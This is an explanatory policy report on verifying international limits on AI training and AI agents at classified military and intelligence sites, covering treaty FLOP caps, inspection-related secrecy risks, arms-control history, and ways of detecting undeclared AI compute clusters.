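# Verifying limits on AI at classified military and intelligence sites

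## What limits on AI would be checked, and where things stand

Verification is how one state checks whether another is keeping an agreement. Nuclear and chemical arms control have depended on it for decades, and since about 2020 a small research field has worked on how to do it for artificial intelligence. If governments agree to limit the AI they build or run, each will want to know that the others have complied. Commercial data centers are already difficult to check. Military and intelligence computing centers are harder, because the host state (the state whose site is under inspection) has good reasons to hide most of what happens there from the inspecting state (the state or international body that does the checking), even if it is complying.

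A few terms come from arms control. A declared site is a facility that the host state has reported under an agreement, and an undeclared site is one it has not reported. States look for undeclared sites with national technical means, which are their own tools for gathering intelligence from outside, such as satellites and signals interception. An agreement may also allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places that another state suspects. It may limit these inspections through managed access, which means negotiated restrictions on what inspectors may see and do inside.

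### Caps on training

Training creates or changes an AI model. A computer runs examples through the model, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce that error. Inference is running the finished model, which leaves the parameters unchanged. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it used, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

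The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on AI far beyond human ability, has proposed a treaty that would cap the computation used in training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

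For models that already exist when the agreement starts, the limit on further training is lower, at 10^23 FLOP. This matters a lot for intelligence services, which would be likely to train any model they buy a little more on their own data.

These numbers are low. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and anyone could download both in 2025. They reason that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and that setting the line too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also call the numbers guesses, and progress in training methods will certainly shift them. On the trend they cite, the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so 10^24 FLOP should now achieve roughly what 3 × 10^24 did when they wrote. For that reason the draft also restricts research into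 better methods, and checking that restriction relies largely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

The FLOP limits need a companion rule about hardware. Scher and colleagues would prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers reach the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. In practice, states would have to declare every larger cluster they own, because inspectors can hardly monitor sites they don't know about.

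### Bans on AI agents

A cap on training would not restrict the use of models that are already trained. Governments may also want a rule on use if those models are already capable enough to worry them. The most likely rule is a ban on AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools, for example by running code or using a network. The ban would still allow narrower AI systems.

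A program that translates an intercepted message or picks out aircraft in satellite photographs is a narrow tool. An agent given an instruction such as "find out who runs this network" decides for itself which databases to search, writes code to sort the results, follows up the names it finds and perhaps logs in to a foreign computer. Many systems fall between the two, such as a chatbot that makes three database queries before it answers, and a treaty would have to draw the line somewhere among them.

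The MIRI draft concentrates on training. Scher and colleagues would allow narrow uses such as self-driving cars, and they acknowledge that controls on training are no longer sufficient if somebody has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. They add that controls on inference would require more invasive measures. These would be unwelcome at a secret site, because a military most wants to hide what it runs its models on and for what purpose.

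### The same chips do both kinds of work

A rack of AI chips can stay within these limits or break them without hardware changes. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Inference sends data through the model in one direction. Training makes the same pass, then a second one backwards to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and then changes the parameters. An operator can switch between training and inference by starting a different program.

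Reinforcement learning further blurs the line between training and inference. The model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success, so the chips can spend much of their time generating attempts, which is inference, before any parameter changes. The difference between an agent and a model that only answers questions lies almost entirely outside the AI chips. An agent can be the same model that answers an analyst's questions, plus ordinary software that passes its output to tools and feeds the results back in.

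Counting chips shows an inspector how much computing a site can do, but the inspector needs other means to find out what the site uses it for. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives examples of claims that one state might want to prove to another: that a cluster does only inference, that the model on it is a particular one that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo builds equipment for this purpose, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. It believes such claims can be verified, but so far it reports only pilots and components, which it presents as one layer on top of intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

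### An imaginary site

A hypothetical military data center holds 5,000 H100-equivalents in 625 servers of eight chips each. The host state has declared the site and says its purpose is intelligence analysis. At the 2025 price, the chips would have cost around $156 million, which a large defense ministry can afford.

How fast could it train a model? Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent by a figure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. For one H100 this comes to 15,824 trillion. Developers can train with 8-bit numbers, so dividing by eight gives the chip's peak rate, 1,978 trillion operations per second. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and a utilization of 50% is the assumption that Scher and colleagues make when they estimate the cost of training runs. That leaves

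15,824 × 10^12 ÷ 8 × 0.5 ≈ 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip.

Under the draft's counting rule, each 8-bit operation counts as one full FLOP. The rule uses the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot halve the official size of a run by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

Together, the 5,000 chips perform just under 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second. The table compares that with the 16 chips that anyone could keep without monitoring.

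| Limit in the MIRI draft | Time for all 5,000 chips | Time for 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring begin) | 34 minutes | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (ceiling on further training of an existing model) | 5.6 hours | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (ceiling on any training run) | 2.3 days | 2 years |

A run in 16-bit arithmetic would take twice as long, which makes little difference. The site could break the main limit over a long weekend. If the operator diverted only a tenth of the chips and kept the other 4,500 on their declared work of intelligence analysis, the site would still pass 10^24 FLOP in 23 days.

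Scher and colleagues set the draft's cluster size at 16 chips partly so that an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware would be infeasibly slow. A new model would take two years to reach the training ceiling on 16 chips, which is slow. But the limit looks too generous for further training of an existing model, which could reach its ceiling in about ten weeks.

### Why an exemption for armed forces would undo a limit

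A government that negotiates an AI treaty may well ask to exempt its armed forces and spy agencies. The imaginary site illustrates the main argument against agreeing. If 5,000 chips can finish a prohibited run in 2.3 days, even a small exemption could defeat the rule. A trained model is a file, so once a military site has produced one, nothing physical prevents the government from copying it to other ministries or to a favored company. A single exempt building could therefore do the forbidden work for a whole country.

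Suspicion would weaken an agreement even if nobody cheated. Scher and colleagues reject the idea of letting states hand over chips for monitoring voluntarily, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some. A legal exemption makes this worse, because neither side could learn what the other did under it, and each would have a reason to use its own as a precaution. Scher and colleagues also estimate that a halt by the United States alone would let the nearest Chinese company catch up in only about six months.

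The danger was mostly hypothetical in 2025, and Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet. But a cap changes the incentives, because once commercial laboratories have to stop, exempt military sites become the only places where a state can lawfully continue. Scher and colleagues name covert state-backed projects inside member countries as one of the main threats to their agreement.

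A narrower exemption would let armed forces run any finished model and forbid them only to train. This would do little for verification, because someone would still have to establish that the 5,000 chips at the classified site are doing only inference, which was the original difficulty. It may still be sensible policy, and it is close to what the MIRI draft would allow everyone.

### Frontier models on classified networks

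Armed forces have already arranged to use frontier models, the most capable models of their day, on classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published on February 28 and amended on March 2, describes one such arrangement. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models in classified settings for all lawful purposes, within three "red lines" that rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field. The March amendment excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, unless they sign a new agreement. The statement also mentions an earlier classified contract between the Pentagon and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, but by then the two had failed to agree on new terms.

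OpenAI says it can independently verify that the red lines hold, because it runs the safety software itself, including classifiers (programs that sort uses into permitted and forbidden), and keeps engineers with security clearances involved. By its account, this is a working form of verification on a classified network. But it depends on conditions that no foreign inspector will have. OpenAI is a domestic supplier, the government has vetted its staff, and it operates the system it is checking. Even a defense ministry and companies in its own country found it hard to agree on terms.

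The arrangement concerns the use of finished models. OpenAI's statement includes no number of chips, locations or list of tasks, and does not show whether anyone also trains models on the same machines. A rival government would learn almost nothing from it about whether a site like the imaginary one was keeping to a training cap.

### The diplomacy in December 2026

Industry has asked for help with verification. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28, 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development. The US and Chinese governments have since agreed to much less.

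Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September and set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The two governments described these in slightly different words, according to ChinaTechNews.com Staff's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese State Council called it an AI dialogue and put the exchange in November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the two sides are discussing the kind of system the MIRI draft would prohibit. China's foreign ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

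*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House did not define an "incident". It also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who welcomed dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Inspectors with a right to enter American data centers would presumably count as global governance. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would be useful, but it would not give either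 side a way to check the other.

Military use of AI came up at the next summit, in Shenzhen. On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is one American official's account of a conversation, and the scope of the agreement is unclear. Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of major military operations only, which would be a much narrower commitment. A week later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

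Even a firm commitment to keep a human in the decision would not cap training or ban agents. An agent could gather the intelligence, choose the targets and write the plan, and a single officer's approval at the end would meet the commitment. Compliance would also be very hard to check from outside, because almost all the evidence is in how a command staff works rather than in its computers.

In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under license because it was trying to build its own supply. If that continues, an inspecting state will face Chinese military clusters full of Chinese-made chips, for which no American manufacturer has sales records.

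As of December 5, 2026, no agreement lets the United States or China inspect the other's AI data centers, civilian or military. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their main unfinished business appears to be tariffs.

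## What a secret site has to protect, and how inspections leak it

A government that admits foreign inspectors to a military computing center risks exposing secrets unrelated to limits on AI. The same worry has hindered arms control talks for a century. An AI data center holds different secrets from a missile factory, but rivals could exploit them in similar ways.

### The secrets

The imaginary site, with its 5,000 H100-equivalents and its declared purpose of intelligence analysis, would have at least seven things to hide.

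| Secret | Who could exploit it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data and sources | The governments and people under surveillance | Abandon a tapped line, or arrest an informant |
| Model weights (the parameters of a trained model) | The inspecting state's agencies and AI companies | Copy the model, or study it for weaknesses |
| Code | Armed forces that expect to face the system | Find out what it looks for and disguise themselves |
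| Total capacity | Foreign defense planners | Judge how much analysis the host could do in a war |
| Timing of heavy use | Foreign intelligence services | Work out which events the host noticed, and how fast |
| Building layout and defenses | Saboteurs and air force planners | Pick out the cooling plant, the cables and the guard posts |
| Location | Anyone who wants to attack or watch the site | Aim missiles at it, or follow its staff home |

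Capacity is hard to keep secret because the host would have to declare the cluster anyway. Weights are hard to protect because a spy needs to succeed only once to take the whole model. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes how an intruder can walk into a data center that several companies share and plant a device near the target's servers or alter the hardware, without any sophisticated hacking. Governments also take risks from outside a site seriously. In 2024 US officials shut down a Chinese-owned data facility in Wyoming because it was near a nuclear missile base.

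### How a power record leaks

Measurements that look harmless can reveal some secrets. Suppose the inspecting state asks only for a meter at the fence that logs the site's electricity use every 15 minutes, with no access to the computers. Assume the site draws 6 megawatts when all its chips are busy and averages 3 in an ordinary month.

A site's power log might show the load rising to 6 megawatts at 2 a.m. one Sunday and staying there for two days. If a rival's submarine left port less than an hour before the rise, the rival can guess from the log that a crisis team came in to work, that the host tracks the rival's submarines, and how long the host takes to raise the alarm. If the load stays flat after the next departure, the rival may conclude that the host missed it, which is even more useful to know.

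The log is also poor evidence about training. A prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP would keep all 5,000 chips busy for 2.3 days, and on this meter it would look much like the crisis. The host might instead offer a monthly total, which wouldn't expose the crisis team. But the site would use 2,160 megawatt-hours in a normal month, and the prohibited run would add only about 170, or 8%, which could pass for a busy month.

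In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, says that a state checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the inspected state can mobilize its computing, where its bottlenecks are, and which facilities do national-security work.

### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat this problem as the main obstacle to arms control in general. They point out that two rivals could both save money by agreeing to the balance of power that an arms race would produce, but rarely do. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why, because a state can prove its honesty by letting in enough inspectors. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model to find out why states don't let them in.

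In the model, one state might arm and another watches it. In each period the first state can invest in new weapons at a cost *k*. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and success is obvious to everyone. If it fails, the watching state still notices the attempt with probability τ. A state caught cheating loses *S*, the surplus that the two sides create by avoiding an arms race or a war. Let *G* stand for how much better off the new weapons would leave the cheat than punishment would. Apart from a small discount for delay, the first state stays honest if

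[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*.

The left side is the chance that cheating is discovered multiplied by the loss. The right side is the expected gain minus the cost. With invented values of λ = 10%, *S* = 4, *G* = 10 and *k* = 0.2, the watching state needs at least an 11% chance of noticing each failed attempt. If the weapons are worth twice as much (*G* = 20), it needs at least a 39% chance.

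The temptation to cheat sets a minimum for monitoring. If spies and satellites can meet it, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the host has to open its sites, which also shows the watching state where the host is weak. The maximum is the level of access beyond which the watching state would gain more by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit what it has learned, than by keeping the deal. If the maximum is below the minimum, no level of inspection is acceptable to both governments. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

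Inspection conflicts more with secrecy when inspectors have to look closely and when other secrets share the building. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for bombs, with a ban on making it into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants, while a state could do the weapons work quickly at many military bases. A secret AI site resembles the weapons work because it could finish a prohibited run within days, on the same machines that hold its intelligence files.

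Their historical evidence begins between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in yards where spies could count them, but they reached no agreement on land or air forces. Allied supervision of Germany had shown that inspectors could check such forces, but Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how little it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

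In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for what became the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, then decided it could not accept them at its own plants. The treaty became possible after the United States proposed access to only one production facility, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

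The cases fit the theory, although Coe and Vaynman chose them and governments had other motives too. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) and James McKeon argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification are domestic and international politics. Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks can block a treaty only because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous to accept. That seems right for some treaties but too simple as a general rule. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and called this a political choice. If so, many governments have signed agreements without asking for much assurance.

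### Three inspections or seven

The best-documented quarrel over inspections and spying arose in the talks on a complete nuclear test ban, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in 1958. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the Western governments wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three visits a year, while the American figure was 20, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 it withdrew the offer and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

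The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, renewed the offer in December 1962 after a misunderstanding. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four visits. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Dean had held the conversations without an interpreter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Kennedy offered precautions to keep inspectors from spying as they traveled. He also admitted that a tremor might occur at the site of a highly sensitive defense installation, called this "a real problem", and said only that the two sides could work out some arrangement.

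By April 1963 the Western request was down to seven. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve", and raised the idea of a quota spread over several years. Their letter is in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

On July 15 Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would no longer accept even one inspection. Harriman assured him that the United States had no intention of spying. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman reported that Khrushchev compared this assurance to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev answered that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as that person looked away.

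In the same conversation Khrushchev offered to admit Western inspectors to railroad junctions, airfields and ports as a guard against surprise attack, but he excluded missile bases. So he would accept foreign inspectors, depending on what they might find. The American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, had guessed the reason a year earlier. In a message reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he wrote that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, and that "probably more important he wants to conceal his relative weakness". The Soviet government was also interested in sensitive American sites. Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* reports that the Soviets proposed to put their automatic seismic stations near Los Alamos, which designed American nuclear weapons, and near Hanford and Savannah River, which produced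 plutonium for them.

In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The United States began preparing a series of higher-yield underground tests that same month.

Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. Science could not have settled the argument, and the difference of four visits probably mattered less than Khrushchev's reluctance to allow any.

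### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to make sure that Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. At the same time, the United States was running a covert campaign to help Iraqi opponents overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman, citing research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

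Inspectors searching for weapons in Iraq had to visit places that could reveal how Saddam was protected. His palaces were large enough to hide a weapons program, and he lived in them. Iraq's Special Security Office had the job of both concealing the weapons programs and protecting Saddam, so an inspector who questioned its officers about weapons could learn how the bodyguards worked. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites connected to Saddam's security. On tapes that foreigners later obtained, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

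Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end those programs. The mistake was easier to make because Iraq had hidden most of its biological program until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Saddam may also have doubted that Washington would ever lift its sanctions, in which case he had little to gain from full cooperation.

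Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could ease the conflict between assurance and secrecy by inspecting a site and reporting only whether the host complies. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but the intelligence service of a UN member infiltrated it. A data center would also have its own version of the Special Security Office, because the administrators who can explain to inspectors what the chips are doing will often know what the analysts are working on.

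### How better analysis could make agreement harder

Daley argues that AI makes the conflict worse because each attempt to fix one part aggravates another. He gives the example of an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Such an agreement is milder than a cap because the runs can go ahead.

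AI systems could help the inspecting state find both violations and secrets in the monitoring data. A series of bare reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these patterns with satellite images and data on hiring and purchases to estimate when a new model will be ready. The host also has to consider what a rival might extract from stored records using AI ten years from now.

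The host therefore restricts the data it hands over. This makes the inspecting state less certain about compliance, and the treaty's domestic opponents there use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks need more access, which revives the host's fear of spying. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

Daley gives no case in which the whole cycle has happened, and some of the history suggests the opposite. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with making the first US–Soviet strategic arms agreement (SALT I) possible, after a similar negotiation failed in 1964. But a satellite photo of a missile silo shows mainly the silo, while a record from a computing center reflects everything the center does. The worry about stored records seems especially serious for a military site, because governments and journalists often reveal operations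 years later. A rival that had kept the power log could match old peaks to those operations, then try to identify the remaining ones.

### The case for privacy-preserving tools

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools can make it possible to check compliance with AI rules without exposing secrets. Cryptography allows one state to run an agreed program on its secret data and show the other only the result, with proof that it used the right program and data. Human inspectors remember what they see, but both states can examine every byte of a program to make sure it passes on nothing extra. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the approach on private data from more than one organization.

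This addresses much of Daley's worry. Suppose the imaginary site sends one message a day, either "within the limits" or "not". A host that complies sends the same message every day, and no future AI could detect a crisis team from 365 identical messages. The electricity meter, by comparison, would produce 35,040 readings a year. The daily message would have to go out at a fixed hour, even on days when the chips were idle, because otherwise its timing would be a clue to the site's activity.

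The harder problem is trusting the equipment behind the message. Harack thinks confidential computing, a commercial technology that shields data while a chip works on it, is good enough for work of low or medium sensitivity. But its designers did not plan for attacks by great powers, and he thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on it for state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break in. He proposes that each state's hardware record cryptographic fingerprints of its work, which the two sides would later check in a neutral data center under joint oversight.

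Somebody would still have to install that hardware at the secret site and check that nobody had tampered with it, which requires the physical access that Shah and Feldman warn about. Daley adds that no treaty safeguard can stop intelligence services from combining its results with information from elsewhere. He mentions research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but does not think it settles whether leakage can be controlled under a whole treaty with a hostile state. The tools can sharply limit what inspectors read, but they do much less to limit where inspectors and their equipment have to go.

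### Why plan for the most secret uses

Given these difficulties, negotiators might prefer to leave secret sites out. A 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately plans for including them. It rests on four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many data centers with little loss of efficiency.
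- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes.
- Future treaties may have to govern even very sensitive uses in detail.

Harack and colleagues want methods that would work even if all of this happened, because such methods should also work in easier conditions. They do not predict that all of it will happen. Scattered training and better algorithms would also make an exemption for secret sites more dangerous, since both make a small hidden site more useful. Harack and colleagues also doubt that spying from outside can replace cooperation, because states cannot reliably see what computations other states are running.

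On these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even then.

Planning for the worst case can help a treaty's opponents. Panda and McKeon advise against worst-case thinking in verification, and Daley describes how opponents of the test ban used it. They pointed out that a country could cheat by muffling a nuclear explosion in a huge underground cavity. This was possible but difficult to do in secret, yet they treated the possibility as a reason to reject any ban. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise cite the country's most secret data center as a reason to reject any agreement.

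Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. If the 5,000 chips were in a separate building, an inspector there would learn nothing about the layout of the command post or its guards. The intelligence files would still have to travel to the chips, though, and the inspecting state would have the building's address.

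## Finding AI hardware that a military has not declared

The hypothetical site's 5,000 H100-equivalents are declared, so a government that meant to break a training cap would be foolish to use them. It could instead set up an undeclared cluster on another base. The inspecting state would then have to detect that cluster from outside, or at least gather enough evidence to request a challenge inspection.

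Webster, an analyst at the Atlantic Council think tank, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a military complex in Beijing could hide a data center for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all intellectual work). Webster found no public evidence of large AI computing there in a preliminary, non-specialist review, but points out that a government committed to a secret program would try to conceal the evidence. The same argument applies to every closed base, so it can't help anyone tell one base from another.

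False alarms can also weaken an agreement by creating suspicion. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress before. It recommends serious intelligence work to determine China's actual progress, using electricity grid data, evidence of chip smuggling, and lists of the most important organizations and researchers.

### What satellites can pick out

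AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually what reveals a data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how this equipment becomes harder to recognize at smaller sites. A building with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and covers only about 2,000 square meters, but it needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building would stand out. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers look like those on a hotel or supermarket. At 100, everything fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

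Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence is Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of a program that recognizes data centers. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a small sample, and they accept that intelligence agencies may do better than public research.

The MIRI treaty draft gives rougher estimates. The table lists them with the time each cluster would need to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

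| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Can outsiders find it? (Scher and colleagues) | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 2.8 hours | Hard to hide | Large power lines and substations |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | Probably | Cooling towers or large chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Unclear | Chillers like a hotel's |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | May become quite difficult below this size | Ordinary air conditioning |

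The main concern is clusters of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 chips, which may escape notice and still finish a prohibited run within days. A second site with 5,000 chips would draw about 6 megawatts, more than any site Clymer's program missed but less than any it reliably found.

These estimates mostly assume that nobody is hiding anything. With deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide.

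Infrared images can show the heat from chips hidden under a roof, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls them particularly promising for this reason. But a base's heating plants, workshops and hangars also give off heat, which makes chips harder to identify, and a military could connect its chips to a building's existing cooling system. Aircraft could take closer pictures, but they would need the host's permission to enter its airspace.

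### How long detection might take

A prohibited run on 5,000 chips would finish before most analysts had ordered a follow-up photograph of the site. To prevent the run, the inspecting state would have to detect the cluster while the host was buying or installing it.

Under Scher and colleagues' timetable, authorities would find and register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of an agreement, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Each deadline is close to the time the smallest cluster in its group would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. However, a cluster of 5,000 could reach that total on day 3, and authorities would have until day 10 to register it.

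The timetable is also a target rather than a forecast. It relies on domestic authorities to search sales records, send in the police and require owners to report their chips. If their own country's armed forces are hiding the cluster, those authorities may not look very hard, and the delay has no obvious upper limit.

### Electricity supply

Scher and colleagues compare the power use of a site with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city. Public satellite images already show the transmission lines that such loads need. A state could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and would also be visible to satellites. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter, since smelters also use a lot of power, to check that none is secretly a data center.

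Electricity records could help with smaller sites, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night while most buildings do not. But cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and of 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A large intelligence service could check the larger sites, but checking 10,000 to 30,000 would be a huge job, even before adding the buildings that only resemble data centers.

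A foreign state would also have to steal the utility's records or get its cooperation. The utility may see only one total for the whole base. If the base already draws 30 megawatts, a 6-megawatt cluster raises the total by a fifth, but a new hospital and some workshops might do the same. The military could also run its own generators or put the chips inside a power plant, an evasion that Wasil and colleagues list.

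Several weak methods can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Three independent methods that each had a 30% chance of finding a cluster would together have a 66% chance. The methods are less independent at a military base, because the same fence keeps out meters, neighbors, delivery drivers and journalists.

### Underground and under water

Moving the chips underground hides the building, but their heat must still be released. Wasil and colleagues mention pumping it into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the extreme case, a data center entirely on the seabed. It considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that draws up to 200 megawatts.

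Dividing a cluster's heat by the amount of seawater that carries it away gives an estimate of the warming that satellites would have to detect. A current of 0.17 meters per second past a cluster 100 meters wide, mixing to a depth of 10 meters, would keep the surface within 0.3°C of normal. Natural variation is at least that large, and coastal currents are usually faster. A 6-megawatt cluster 30 meters wide would need a current of only about 0.02 meters per second to stay within the same 0.3°C.

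Sound is a little more useful. The cluster's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometers away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the host's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so someone would still have to send an underwater drone to check the source.

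Teague and colleagues think that outsiders are much more likely to notice construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that a large cluster needs. Repairs are the other weakness. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips for 54 days, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Cables are hard to replace in sealed capsules on the seabed.

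This objection applies to frontier training and is much weaker under a low cap. If interruptions rise in proportion to chips and time, a run of 2.3 days on 5,000 chips would stop about five times, which a determined state could tolerate. A low cap therefore makes awkward hiding places more practical, because a run that breaks it can be small.

Teague and colleagues expect a cheating state to prefer a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can walk in and equipment can arrive in normal deliveries. Armed forces can hide hardware more easily because they already own bunkers and tunnels. Satellites will not see any construction if the digging ended years before the agreement.

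### AI chips in an ordinary classified computing center

A military could also put the chips in a known computing center. Armed forces need large computers for logistics, weather forecasts and code-breaking. A center that draws 12 megawatts could replace half its ordinary servers with 5,000 AI chips without changing its power use or cooling, so the replacement would not be visible from outside.

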